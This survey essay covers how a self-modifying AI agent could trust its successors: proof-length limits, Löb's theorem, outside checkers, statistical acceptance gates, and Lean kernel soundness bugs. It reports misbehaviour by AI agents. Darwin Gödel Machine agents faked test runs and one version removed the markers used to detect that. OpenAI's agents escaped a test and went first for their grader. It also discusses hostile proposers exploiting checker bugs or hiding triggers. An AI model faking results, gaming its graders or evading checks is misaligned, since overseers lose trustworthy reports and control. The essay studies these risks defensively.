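A much shorter argument uses partial definitions of truth, as Artemov's procedure does. A proof of N symbols contains no sentence longer than N symbols, so T can define truth for every sentence that might occur in it. T then proves that the axioms among these sentences are true and that the inference rules preserve truth, so the proof's conclusion is true. A single argument covers every φ, so the parent doesn't need to know which action the successor will choose.

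Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reviews how long such arguments have to be. He focuses on the sentence Con_T(n), which says that no proof of a contradiction in the theory T has length n. A parent needs roughly this to approve the machine that looks for two numbers with sum 8 and product 12. When T is Peano arithmetic or standard set theory, it has a proof of Con_T(n) whose length is at most some fixed power of n. For certain theories with finitely many axioms, the length grows only in proportion to n, if proofs may name an object once they have shown that it exists.

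The exponent can determine whether the argument for trusting proofs up to a given length is short enough to store. Suppose the limit is a billion symbols, the size of a file with ten million lines of 100 symbols each. An argument ten times as long as the limit would fit on an ordinary disk, but one whose length was the cube of the limit would have 10²⁷ symbols, more than any computer could store.

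Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that, for some ε > 0, every proof of Con_T(n) in T has at least n^ε symbols. His argument adapts Gödel's, using a sentence that amounts to "I have no proof in T of at most n symbols". If T is consistent, this sentence is true, so any proof of it in T has more than n symbols. But T can derive the sentence from Con_T(n) in relatively few steps, so a very short proof of Con_T(n) would give a proof of the sentence with at most n symbols, which is impossible.

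*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from this bound. If T proved its own consistency outright, substituting any particular n would give a proof of Con_T(n). The substitution would add only about as many symbols as n has digits, far fewer than n^ε when n is large.

The length of the argument also limits chains of successors. Suppose each agent has a limit on the length of its proofs, and showing that proofs of up to N symbols can be trusted takes 10N symbols. An agent with a limit of 10¹² symbols can approve a successor with a limit of 10¹¹, which can approve one with a limit of 10¹⁰. After nine rewrites, the limit is down to 1,000 symbols. This chain is finite like the ladder of theories, except that each successor has shorter proofs instead of weaker axioms.

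For a successor to keep its parent's limit, the parent would have to prove, in about N symbols, that there are no contradictions of up to N symbols. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open question whether its formal system can do this. The paper also shows why this shouldn't be assumed, using a program much like r, which searches for a short proof of its own safety and misbehaves if it finds one. The search fails, but a proof that it fails would quickly give a proof that the program is safe, and no proof of the program's safety fits within the limit. So a proof that a search fails can be longer than any proof the search examined.

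A consistent T can never prove the consistency of a theory stronger than itself, but it can sometimes give a fairly short proof that no short proof in that theory reaches a contradiction. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) gives an example in which the stronger theory is Peano arithmetic plus a weakened statement of Peano arithmetic's consistency, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. For each n, Peano arithmetic can prove that no proof of up to n symbols in the stronger theory reaches a contradiction, and the length of its proof is polynomial in n.

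Pudlák conjectures that for larger upgrades, where the successor's theory proves the parent's theory consistent, the length of the parent's arguments grows faster than any power of n. Proving this would also prove that P and NP differ, so he expects a proof to be extremely difficult. If he is right, a parent could feasibly approve a successor with much stronger axioms only for very short proofs.

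A limit on proof length excludes longer proofs even when they are valid. A successor with a limit of a billion symbols has to reject a valid safety proof that is one symbol longer.

### Löb's theorem for short proofs

It would be convenient to have one compact argument that covered every limit, instead of a long one for each. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that the obstacle then returns. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "action x is at least as good as the fallback for an agent with limit k". A simple case of his theorem says:

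If T proves "for every k, p(k) holds whenever it has a proof of at most k symbols", then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

For large k, a parent with a general reason to trust short proofs of p(k) could therefore have proved p(k) directly. If T is sound and x is a bad action for agents with large limits, T provides no such reason.

The proof follows Löb's original steps, with a count of the symbols in each one. Its central sentence, ψ(k), is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k)". A general proof of ψ(k) for all large k has some fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many symbols as k has digits. For large k the resulting proof counts as short, so T can prove that ψ(k) has a short proof, and p(k) follows.

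Critch's theorem applies to a single argument that covers all limits, which would need only a few extra symbols at each one. The argument about truth falls outside the theorem because it is different for each limit, and its length grows as a power of the limit.

One of Critch's assumptions concerns how many symbols T needs to prove that a sentence has a proof of m symbols. He thought it reasonable to expect a number proportional to m in real theorem provers, since checking a proof mostly consists of comparing strings. His theorem allows for larger numbers, but the limit on proof length then has to grow faster with k.

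Ten years later, Duclaux and colleagues proved a version of the theorem in Lean for one specific system, an extension of Peano arithmetic. They proved that the cost is at most a polynomial in m of degree 16, rather than assuming that it is proportional to m. This bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with k. The project contains about 159,000 lines of Lean, mostly written by AI agents, and about 96,000 of those lines prove this bound.

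The result removes an assumption but has little bearing on proofs of practical length. If the overhead were the sixteenth power of the number of binary digits in k, it would fall below k only when k exceeded roughly 3 × 10³², and no computer could store a proof that long. The true overhead may be much lower, in which case the obstacle would appear at much smaller values of k.

The same theorem can help agents rely on one another. Critch describes a program, FairBot, that cooperates with another program if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate with it. For large k, two copies of FairBot cooperate, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got this outcome wrong at first. The copies cooperate because T proves from their code that a short enough proof of cooperation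 would cause cooperation. By the theorem, T then proves that they cooperate, and both copies find the proof.

Finding the proof makes the statement about FairBot true. A parent can't rely on this effect when it judges a successor, because whether an action is good doesn't depend on the successor proving that it is.

### A checker outside the agent's reach

The parent has to vouch for its successor's proofs only if the successor will decide for itself which proofs to accept. Designers can instead keep one checker outside everything the agent is allowed to change, and have it check every later change. The agent never has to prove that the checker is trustworthy, because the people who installed it have already decided to trust it.

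Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, applies this idea to programming languages that let a program change the interpreter that runs it. These languages date from the 1980s. They were elegant but almost impossible to reason about, because the meaning of a program could change while it was running. Amin proposes accepting a change only when it comes with evidence that a small, trusted gate can check. The change may come from a person, a language model or a search program.

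In her main example, an interpreter runs the user's program, a second interpreter runs the first, and so on up a tower. The rule that the lowest interpreter uses to apply a function is ordinary data one level up, so a program can try to replace it. The gate between the two levels allows this only with a proof, checked by Lean, that the new interpreter is a *conservative extension* of the old one. Roughly, this means programs that already worked still give the same results.

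In this language, the function comes first, so (+ 1 2) gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) would normally be an error, since 2 is not a function. One proposed change treats a number in first place as an instruction to multiply. The gate admits this change, and (2 3 4) then gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Another proposed change adds a wrapper that doubles every numerical result. The wrapper would change the result of (+ 1 2) to 6, so no proof of conservative extension exists, and the gate rejects it before it can affect the running system.

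If these checks show that each new interpreter preserves the results of the one before, the latest interpreter preserves the results of the first, however many changes there have been. People can draw this conclusion from outside, relying on Lean's logic, and the interpreters don't have to reason about it.

A conservative extension can still be unsafe. A program that used to stop with an error may now continue running, and the error may have been the only thing preventing harm. The policy also blocks some improvements. If the original interpreter gets a sum wrong, the gate has to reject a correction because it changes an existing result.

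The policy that each of Amin's gates enforces is also data, and a program can change it, but only through the gate one level up, and so on up the tower. Nothing inside the tower justifies its top. Every gate relies on the same proof checker, which no program may alter, and people have to trust that checker and its logic on other grounds. Adding a level lets programs revise one more policy, but it gives people no further reason to trust the checker.

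The Löbian obstacle can also reappear between levels. A higher gate might accept a new policy only with a proof that every change the policy will ever admit is a conservative extension. If the new policy admits changes on the strength of Lean proofs, this amounts to requiring Lean's logic to prove that its own proofs about such changes are sound. A weaker requirement, such as that the new policy must still demand a Lean proof of conservative extension, avoids the difficulty because a program can confirm it by inspecting the policy. Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection among her open questions.

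Designers who use an outside checker give up unrestricted self-improvement. The agent may find a better logic or a faster checker, but it can't install either without human approval. This seems a small restriction, since an agent can become far more capable without changing the rules for approving its changes. The larger worry is that the checker controls only the changes submitted to it. Abram Demski, who has worked on self-modifying agents for years, doubts that a fixed outside checker is enough for trained systems whose learned algorithms people don't understand. He thinks nobody knows how to rule out that such a system contains goal-directed parts with their own preferences about self-improvement.

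### Expected utility in place of proof

Demski has moved away from the proof-based approach altogether. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that they need techniques that look less suspect than those in the logical repairs. He also thinks expected utility better describes how agents act. Above all, he would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, including that it would try to preserve them, than require a safety proof for each action.

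In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) offer first results of this kind, which they describe as mathematical sketches. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They ask when an agent that could change its future choices would leave them alone.

Their agents follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT). After an observation, such an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility according to its original beliefs, as if it were choosing in advance how to respond. In a version called UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations together. It never gains by modifying itself, provided that its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. But this hardly counts as trust, because the agent has already worked out everything it will do.

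UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it chooses one response at a time, without knowing the others, but this can lead to worse results. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, and wipes its memory in between. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too. It would then have a good reason to rewrite its other choice.

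Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modification if five assumptions hold:

- Each modification changes the agent's response to one other observation, and can't install a further modification.
- A modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it, if the agent would have given the new response anyway.
- The agent expects a response that it chooses by maximising to be worth at least as much as the best response it could name now.
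- The agent is certain that the response that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination, which rules out cases like the two buttons.
- The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it may not know which action that will produce.

For example, suppose the agent could fix tomorrow's response today, and the best response it can name is worth 0.8. By the third assumption, it expects the response it would choose tomorrow to be worth at least 0.8. From the fourth and fifth assumptions, it can conclude that it will actually give that response if it does not modify itself. It therefore gains nothing by fixing the response now.

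The third assumption serves the same purpose as the soundness schema did for a proof-based agent. Demski and colleagues assume it without proof and admit that it is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also point out that the agent needs probabilities for statements about its own probabilities, which are hard to define without contradiction. For agents with limited computing power, they hope to build on *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. But an agent's earliest beliefs under this method can be almost arbitrary, and updateless agents act on their earliest beliefs.

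If T is sound, an agent that accepts only proven successors does at least as well as its fallback. The theorem about UDT 1.0 doesn't guarantee actual performance, because it concerns only what the agent expects. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs or a harmful goal could satisfy all five assumptions and keep those beliefs or that goal forever. The theorem also allows a modification that the agent considers exactly as good as doing nothing.

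### Testing with an error budget

An agent can also rely on evidence from tests. The main objection was that each test has some chance of error, and these chances add up over a billion rewrites. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, answer this objection with an error budget for the agent's whole lifetime.

One approach first fixes a score and a distribution of test cases, and defines a system's utility as its average score on that distribution. A proposer, which doesn't have to be trusted, suggests a replacement for the current system. A gate then freezes both systems, compares them on newly drawn cases, and installs the replacement only if a statistical test shows an improvement, at an error level chosen before the cases are drawn. If the error levels for all attempts add up to at most δ, the probability that the gate ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement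 is also at most δ.

One suitable limit on the chance of error for attempt number k is δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ at 5%, the gate allows a 2.5% chance of error on the first attempt, 0.83% on the second and 0.42% on the third. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts follow.

Later changes therefore need stronger evidence, but the amount needed grows slowly. By a formula that Wu and colleagues give for one standard test, about 236,000 comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of recognising a gain of 0.01 on the first attempt, and about 1.3 million are enough on the billionth. So Fallenstein's billion rewrites don't by themselves make statistical methods impractical.

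The growth matters more when evidence is scarce. In one of their calculations, the gate may make at most 512 comparisons, and the change is worth 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. At an error level of 5%, their test detects the improvement 28.7% of the time. At the level for the tenth attempt, it detects the improvement only 4.6% of the time, and no test could exceed 14.6%. They also prove that if the strength of the evidence from any one attempt has a fixed limit, the gate will accept only finitely many changes.

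Wu and colleagues tested the method on a program that estimates integrals and can adjust how finely it divides each interval. They ran it 2,000 times, with 40 rounds of proposed changes in each run. A policy that adopted whatever looked better in a quick screening made at least one bad change in 76.5% of runs and solved 75.8% of the tasks at the end. The method made no bad changes and solved 77.7%, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler policy that used the 5% level every time, with no lifetime budget, also made no bad changes and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the method.

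In simulations with noisier evidence, the budget reduced the share of runs containing a mistaken change from 3.35–3.95% under the simpler policy to 0.15–0.20%. But nearly all the mistakes it avoided were changes that made no difference. It also rejected useful changes, and final utility was lower than under the simpler policy in all four settings.

Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier under the gate. In 25,000 test draws, the first proposed replacement was right where the current model was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times. The gate installed the replacement, and accuracy on a separate set of images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second proposal had looked 0.4 percentage points better during development, but the corresponding counts in the gate's test were 401 and 405, so the gate kept the current model. The experiment shows that the procedure works from start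 to finish, but two decisions are too few to show how often it errs. They also no longer count several gains from their earlier experiments as certified.

The guarantee holds only if proposed changes can't touch the scoring program, the test data or the record of the remaining budget, so statistical acceptance also needs an outside checker. Two later systems, Biswa Sengupta's SEA (July 2026) and Safe Harness by Qianshu Cai and colleagues (September), build on or analyse the same ideas. Wu and colleagues note that SEA does not prove that its components remain safe when combined, since the system's own changes alter its operating conditions.

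This kind of evidence doesn't provide certainty, but the more serious problem for safety is that its guarantee covers only an average, whereas a proof can establish that no input leads to a forbidden action. If one input in a million leads to disaster, 25,000 random draws will miss it about 97.5% of the time, and a replacement that is better on the other inputs will probably pass. A hostile proposer could also choose a trigger that never occurs in the test distribution, such as a date next year. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't bound catastrophic losses.

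### Keeping whatever still works

The best-known descendant of the original Gödel machine has no error budget. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of the versions it produces. In each round, the system picks some versions from the archive, and each modifies itself to produce a new one. The system tests the new versions on programming tasks, archives those that still run and can still edit code, and discards the rest.

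A new version can therefore enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. The researchers allow this because a change that lowers the score at first may lead to a better version several generations later. The best version solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks it was tested on, compared with 20% for the first version. On Polyglot, which tests coding in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

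These gains came without any proof, and no practical Gödel machine has matched them. But the system offers no guarantee about a new version beyond its results on the tasks. Sakana AI, which helped to develop it, reported that some agents had claimed to run tests that they never ran. When the researchers asked the system to fix this, one version removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims. It had no access to the scoring program itself, but removing the markers was enough to get credit for solving the problem.

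The system also could not change its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, although the researchers hoped to allow this in future work. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the later systems Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search chooses parents. It judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, because an agent with a high score may produce poor successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure as an approximation to the Gödel-machine ideal. The measure is still an estimate from tests, so it can't support a claim about every input or every later version.

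## What today's provers, checkers and specifications can deliver

Developers of self-improving agents have mostly relied on tests. Until recently they had little choice, because AI systems could rarely prove anything about a realistic program, but by late 2026 such proofs had become much easier to obtain. An agent that receives one still needs a correct checker and a theorem that means what its designers think it means.

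### How often AI systems can supply a proof

In 2025, researchers measured progress partly by *vericoding*, in which a person writes a specification and an AI system must write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. On the easier task of proving that finished code meets its specification, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

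Those figures are already out of date. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which runs Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable 5 without extra training. The model can hand parts of a proof to copies of itself, which can do the same, and the hardest proofs took more than 300 copies. One of the tests was NTP4VC, a set of 600 statements that must be true for certain pieces of industrial software to be correct. EasyProver proved 588 of them and showed that another nine were false as written. In an earlier study, specialised provers had proved at most 3%. EasyProver also proved or refuted all 189 tasks in VERINA, a collection of programming problems on which the best model in the original 2025 study scored 4.9%.

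Because these benchmarks had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one called AEGIS. An AI agent writes Rust programs that solve problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and a tool translates each program into Lean. A program qualifies only if it passes its tests and its Rust and Lean versions give the same outputs, and 2,045 of 2,356 programs qualified. A second agent then writes statements about each program, for example that it always finishes or always returns the right answer.

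The translation keeps the details of machine arithmetic, which make the proofs much harder. For example, a program might average two 32-bit numbers by adding them and halving the sum. The formula is correct, but if both numbers are 3 billion, their sum doesn't fit in 32 bits and the program fails, so nobody can prove that it always returns the average. The programmer has to limit the inputs or rearrange the calculation.

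EasyProver proved 1,054 (52.7%) of a sample of 2,000 AEGIS statements, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. It proved 84.1% of the statements about special cases but 31.0% of the explicit contracts. Its success rate fell from 66.7% on easy LeetCode problems to 37.6% on hard ones. Some of the unproved statements may be false, and others may need more time.

All these programs are single functions that store nothing between calls, so the results don't show how often EasyProver could prove that a successor with millions of lines of code is safe. They do suggest that a developer who designs ordinary software with proof in mind can now expect an AI system to supply many of the proofs.

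An AI system that can edit a proof file may cheat by weakening the theorem, adding a convenient axiom or leaving a gap marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. EasyProver fixes the theorem before the search begins and accepts only finished proofs that use approved axioms. An agent takes the same precaution when it writes its own target theorem instead of using one from the proposer.

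### Mathematics that readers can check

Recent mathematics offers the clearest examples of proofs that people can check but did not find. In October 2026, OpenAI published a catalogue of manuscripts by an internal model, which it had given roughly four thousand problems. Kang and Kim counted 719 manuscripts in early October, many with Lean proofs. One result is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's model Claude has produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The security company Trail of Bits (2026) mentions the proof's vast size in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*.

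Anyone with the right software can recheck such a proof without understanding its ideas. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares proof checkers, includes a 1.5-gigabyte test named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow. Lean's official checker takes about 11 minutes of processor time to check it, and the fastest checker there takes about 16 seconds. The test is larger than the proposer's ten-million-line file would be, so checking a proof of that size is now routine.

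People still have to read the theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that lists its twelve main theorems, the files that contain them and the axioms each one uses. To learn what Lean has confirmed, a reader can study twelve statements instead of 249 pages, but also has to check that the Lean definitions of their terms match the usual ones.

This trade-off suits mathematicians very well, because a theorem about the zeta function concerns only the zeta function. But nobody deploys the zeta function, as Kang and Kim point out. A theorem about a successor has to apply to a machine that will run in the world, possibly while someone is trying to break it.

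### The small program that everyone has to trust

Most of Lean's code helps people and AI systems find proofs. This code can have bugs without letting false theorems pass, because a much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks the candidate proofs. A shorter kernel is easier to inspect. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for another proof language, Metamath, that has only 300 lines of Python.

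The trusted part can easily grow beyond the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes native_decide, a Lean command that settles a statement by running compiled code. Anyone who accepts such a proof has to trust the entire Lean compiler, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of False, Lean's name for a contradiction. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, another command could report success even though no proof had passed the ordinary kernel check.

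Trail of Bits found a similar problem while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean displayed a tiny, meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. This happened because the compiled version of a function that extracts pieces of text did not match its definition in Lean's logic, not because of a flaw in the kernel's rules.

The kernel also had several serious bugs in 2026. The table lists five from the release notes of Lean (2026). Each allowed a proof of False and was found by AI or with its help. Anything can be proved from False, so each bug could have allowed a proof that a harmful successor is safe. Lean's notes for August list three more soundness bugs, but not who found them. An invalid proof that exploited one of these three could pass the recommended procedure for untrusted proofs unless an independent checker also examined it.

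| Fixed in 2026 | Flaw | Who found it | Would another check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A definition could contain a variable that nothing had introduced | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, the recommended procedure for untrusted proofs |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on certain nested data types | Ramana Kumar, in AI-assisted work | Yes, an up-to-date version of the independent checker nanoda |
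| 14 September | The answer to "are these two expressions equal?" could depend on earlier questions | OpenAI's internal models | Yes, nanoda |
| 14 September | The kernel answered "no" to a question about a malformed expression instead of rejecting it | OpenAI's internal models | Not nanoda, but probably the checker Lean4Lean |
| 14 September | A 32-bit counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory | OpenAI's internal models | Yes, any checker that doesn't use Lean's runtime software |

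The second bug became public through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. According to skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which quotes Lean's own account, Kumar published the AI-assisted disproof on 25 July. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

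The usual way to check a suspicious proof is with Lean's *Comparator*, which can run both Lean's kernel and a separate checker, nanoda, on the proof. Comparator alone was not enough to stop the July exploit. Nanoda did not have the same bug as the kernel, but the Lean project warned that a single file could exploit the kernel's bug and a different one in nanoda. Kumar had shown this with a very recently fixed nanoda bug.

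The September bugs are especially relevant to an agent that takes proofs from a proposer. The Lean developers note that people who write and check their own proofs would not hit these bugs by accident, because each requires a deliberately constructed file. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bugs so that the developers could fix them, but a hostile proposer with the same abilities would keep them secret and construct such a file to exploit them. Kang and Kim observe that in the July test from which OpenAI's agents escaped, the agents' first target was the program that graded them.

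### What independent checkers add

An agent can require several checkers to accept a proof. A false theorem is then accepted only if every checker wrongly accepts the same file. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 entries, written in languages including Rust, Haskell and COBOL. The official checker rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test collection and accepted all 150 valid ones. Nine of the other entries accepted at least one invalid proof.

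A perfect score is reassuring, but the tests can only include kinds of error that somebody has thought of, and a hostile proposer would look for a new one. Adding checkers also has a drawback, because an agent that requires them all to agree must refuse a valid proof if any one of them wrongly rejects it.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that this kind of trust never has a secure foundation, because relying on a Lean proof means trusting the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, the operating system and even part of the neural network that produced the proof. It adds that independent checkers missed the July error because they had the same blind spots as the kernel.

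The argument is right that a checker runs on other software, and the memory bug shows that this matters. But the neural network does not belong on the list, because the checker reads only the finished file. The argument's account of July also conflicts with Lean's release notes, which attribute nanoda's failure to an unrelated bug. The argument fits September better, when nanoda accepted one of the bogus proofs that the kernel also accepted. Independent checkers reduce the risk most when different people write them from the mathematical rules, in different languages, instead of copying an existing design.

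Another approach is to prove that the checker works. *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents a complete checker written in Lean, so one can prove theorems about it in Lean. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the official checker and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. So far the project has proved only some of the theorems needed, and a finished proof would still depend on a checker. Kang and Kim add that "this checker accepts only valid proofs" is a claim about every possible input, as is the claim that a successor is safe.

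### How a simple checker can approve a stronger one

Lean's kernel has to be fast, and one of the September bugs came from a shortcut for remembering earlier answers. Jared Davis found a way to combine a simple checker with a fast one in Milawa, a theorem prover that he described in his 2009 doctoral thesis. Milawa starts with a checker that accepts only basic inference steps. A user can replace it with a checker that accepts larger steps, but the first checker must accept a proof of this statement:

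For every text p and every sentence φ, if the new checker accepts p as a proof of φ, then φ has a proof that uses only basic steps.

For example, suppose the basic rule is that "A or B" and "not-A or C" together give "B or C", and that "not-A or A" is an axiom. To turn "A or B" into "B or A", the first checker needs one line for the axiom and another for the rule, with A in place of C. The new checker can do this in one step. To justify this step, we only have to show once that the two basic lines always work.

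The new checker can then check the proof about a third checker, and so on. If every step at one level replaced ten steps at the level below, one step ten levels up would replace ten billion basic steps, which no computer would have to write out.

Gödel's second theorem does not rule out this proof, because the system can prove the statement without proving its own consistency. The statement is only that φ is provable, not that φ is true. It would hold even if the basic system were inconsistent, because every sentence would then have a basic proof. Every level has the same theorems, so the new checker is faster but not logically stronger.

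Milawa relies on one step that its logic cannot justify, which Davis built into the program. It treats a sentence as a theorem once it has established that a basic proof exists, much like Weaver's rule that □φ may license whatever φ licenses. As with Weaver's rule, the step is safe if the basic system is sound, but consistency alone does not guarantee safety. Consistency is enough if the statement that a basic proof exists also gives a method for calculating that proof, because a calculation can then confirm or refute the statement for any particular text.

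A parent can use Davis's method to adopt a much faster checker, provided its designers have already allowed it to act on provable sentences. The method cannot correct a mistake in the first checker, and such a mistake could cause that checker to accept a false statement about the second, so the first checker should be as simple as possible. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used a separate proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa is sound, including the machine code that runs it. That proof relies on HOL4's logic, which is stronger than Milawa's.

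### A valid proof and an unsafe successor

Even a perfect checker establishes only the theorem it checks. Suppose an agent manages the files on a company's server, and its designers want a successor that frees disk space without losing data. They specify that whenever the successor deletes a file, another file with the same contents must exist. The proposer offers a successor that copies old files to a temporary folder and then deletes the originals. The proof that it meets the specification is short and valid, because each copy exists at the moment of deletion. But the operating system empties the temporary folder whenever the server restarts, so the company loses those files at the next restart.

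The designers could require instead that the contents of every original file still exist at every later time. Whether T proves this for the same successor depends on whether the formal model of the server includes restarts. If it doesn't, nothing in the model empties the folder, so T proves the stronger specification too, and the company still loses its files when the real server restarts. If the model does include restarts, T refutes the specification and the proposer has to find another design.

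Suppose the next successor moves old files to a permanent archive. Even if the model is accurate, the successor could satisfy the stronger specification while sending a copy of every file to a competitor, because the specification doesn't restrict who may read the files.

Finally, the server runs machine code with the help of other software, not the formal description of the successor. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, shared by bumbledraven (2026), describes an attack on a program that had been proved correct in Lean. The attack revealed two bugs, and a commenter pointed out that neither contradicted the proof. One let an attacker stop the program from working, which the specification had not ruled out. The other was a memory error in the runtime software, which the proof assumed to be correct.

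Kang and Kim list four conditions that a safety proof depends on but cannot establish:

- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The theory is consistent.
- The formal definition of a violation captures what people mean by one.
- The real system can do nothing that the model cannot.

Many proofs can share the first three, so people can examine them carefully once and reuse the result, but the fourth needs a new investigation for each system. Kang and Kim also think it is much better to depend on the consistency of a standard theory than on the untested safety of a new program, because logicians have studied that consistency for a century.

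### Finding mistakes in a specification

AI systems are not yet reliable judges of whether a formal statement means what people intended. *AI4SLT* (2026), which formalises part of statistical learning theory in Lean, describes three false statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI that had written them. One used a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, which works for a steadily falling curve but not for one that rises in the middle. The AI kept rewriting its unfinished proofs, and a person had to construct counterexamples to discover that the statements were false.

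Those mistakes came to light partly because the AI got stuck trying to prove false statements, which have no valid proof. The file-copying specification is more dangerous because the successor satisfies it. The proof succeeds easily, so nothing prompts anyone to re-examine the specification.

Designers can search for such mistakes in several ways. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. Ganguly and colleagues run a program that tries many concrete inputs in search of a counterexample, which can expose a false statement with little effort. They also produce faulty programs by making small changes to correct ones. Designers could use these to test a specification, since if an obviously faulty program satisfies the specification, the specification is too weak. For the server, someone might write a successor that deletes everything a minute after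 copying it, then check whether the specification rules it out. Like any test, this finds only the faults that somebody thinks of.

### The case for provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control over highly capable AI, and they would deploy such AI only as proof-carrying code. People would write the specifications with help from AI, but they would not let an AI write the checker. In his talk, Tegmark says that people don't have to read the program or the proof, both of which may be far too long.

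The plan covers computer chips and also secure devices that would control laboratories, drones and weapons. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a terrorist who wants an AI to design a virus. The design program would produce only things that are provably safe for humans, the data centre would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesis machine would not make the virus's DNA.

They support the plan with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that a sentence has a proof if it is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. They note that real computers have finitely many states, and conclude that a safety property without a proof must have a violation, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

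This conclusion is right for an exact model of a closed machine, because a proof could go through every state. It also covers the program q, which searches forever for a proof of its own safety, because q would eventually run out of memory on a real computer. But a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory can have more than 10³⁰⁰ states, so a safe machine might have no proof short enough to write down, and not having found a proof doesn't show that a machine is unsafe.

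### Objections about hardware, neural networks and harm

The condition about the real system is a serious problem for proposals that extend to the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the guarantee to a law of physics, such as the one that rules out perpetual motion machines, but a proof about a chip assumes that the chip behaves like its model. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could change data in memory that it had no permission to touch by repeatedly reading neighbouring memory cells. Ordinary proofs about software assume that this cannot happen.

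Tegmark and Omohundro's list of open challenges includes calculating how far a physical device can depart from its mathematical model, building provably accurate sensors, and detecting every physically possible form of tampering. They suggest chips that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with the chip. They also accept that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, so the wider system has to survive the loss. These measures would make an attack much harder. But only measurement can show whether a physical model is accurate, so the final guarantee cannot be more certain than the measurements.

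Neural networks pose a different difficulty because their designers train them instead of writing explicit rules, and nobody knows how to state and prove most of the properties that matter for a large language model. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore use networks to discover algorithms but deploy ordinary programs. Tegmark gives the example of a researcher who invents a way to steer a rocket. We would ask him to write a program and then verify it, rather than have him steer the rocket himself.

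He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to express more of what they know as code. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that a network might be able to do this only once it is as capable as a human, which some researchers think would be too late. As an alternative, they propose having a second AI study the first network's internal workings and extract the algorithm.

The rocket is a favourable example because engineers can write down where it should go and how large an error they will accept. Honest answers and good medical advice are much harder to define formally. A program extracted from a chatbot might be easier to read than the network, but its designers would still need to define honesty before they could prove the program honest.

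The same problem arises in defining harm. A synthesis machine can compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences, and engineers could prove that it always makes the comparison. But "provably safe for humans" would also have to cover viruses nobody has seen before, which would require an accurate model of how viruses affect the human body.

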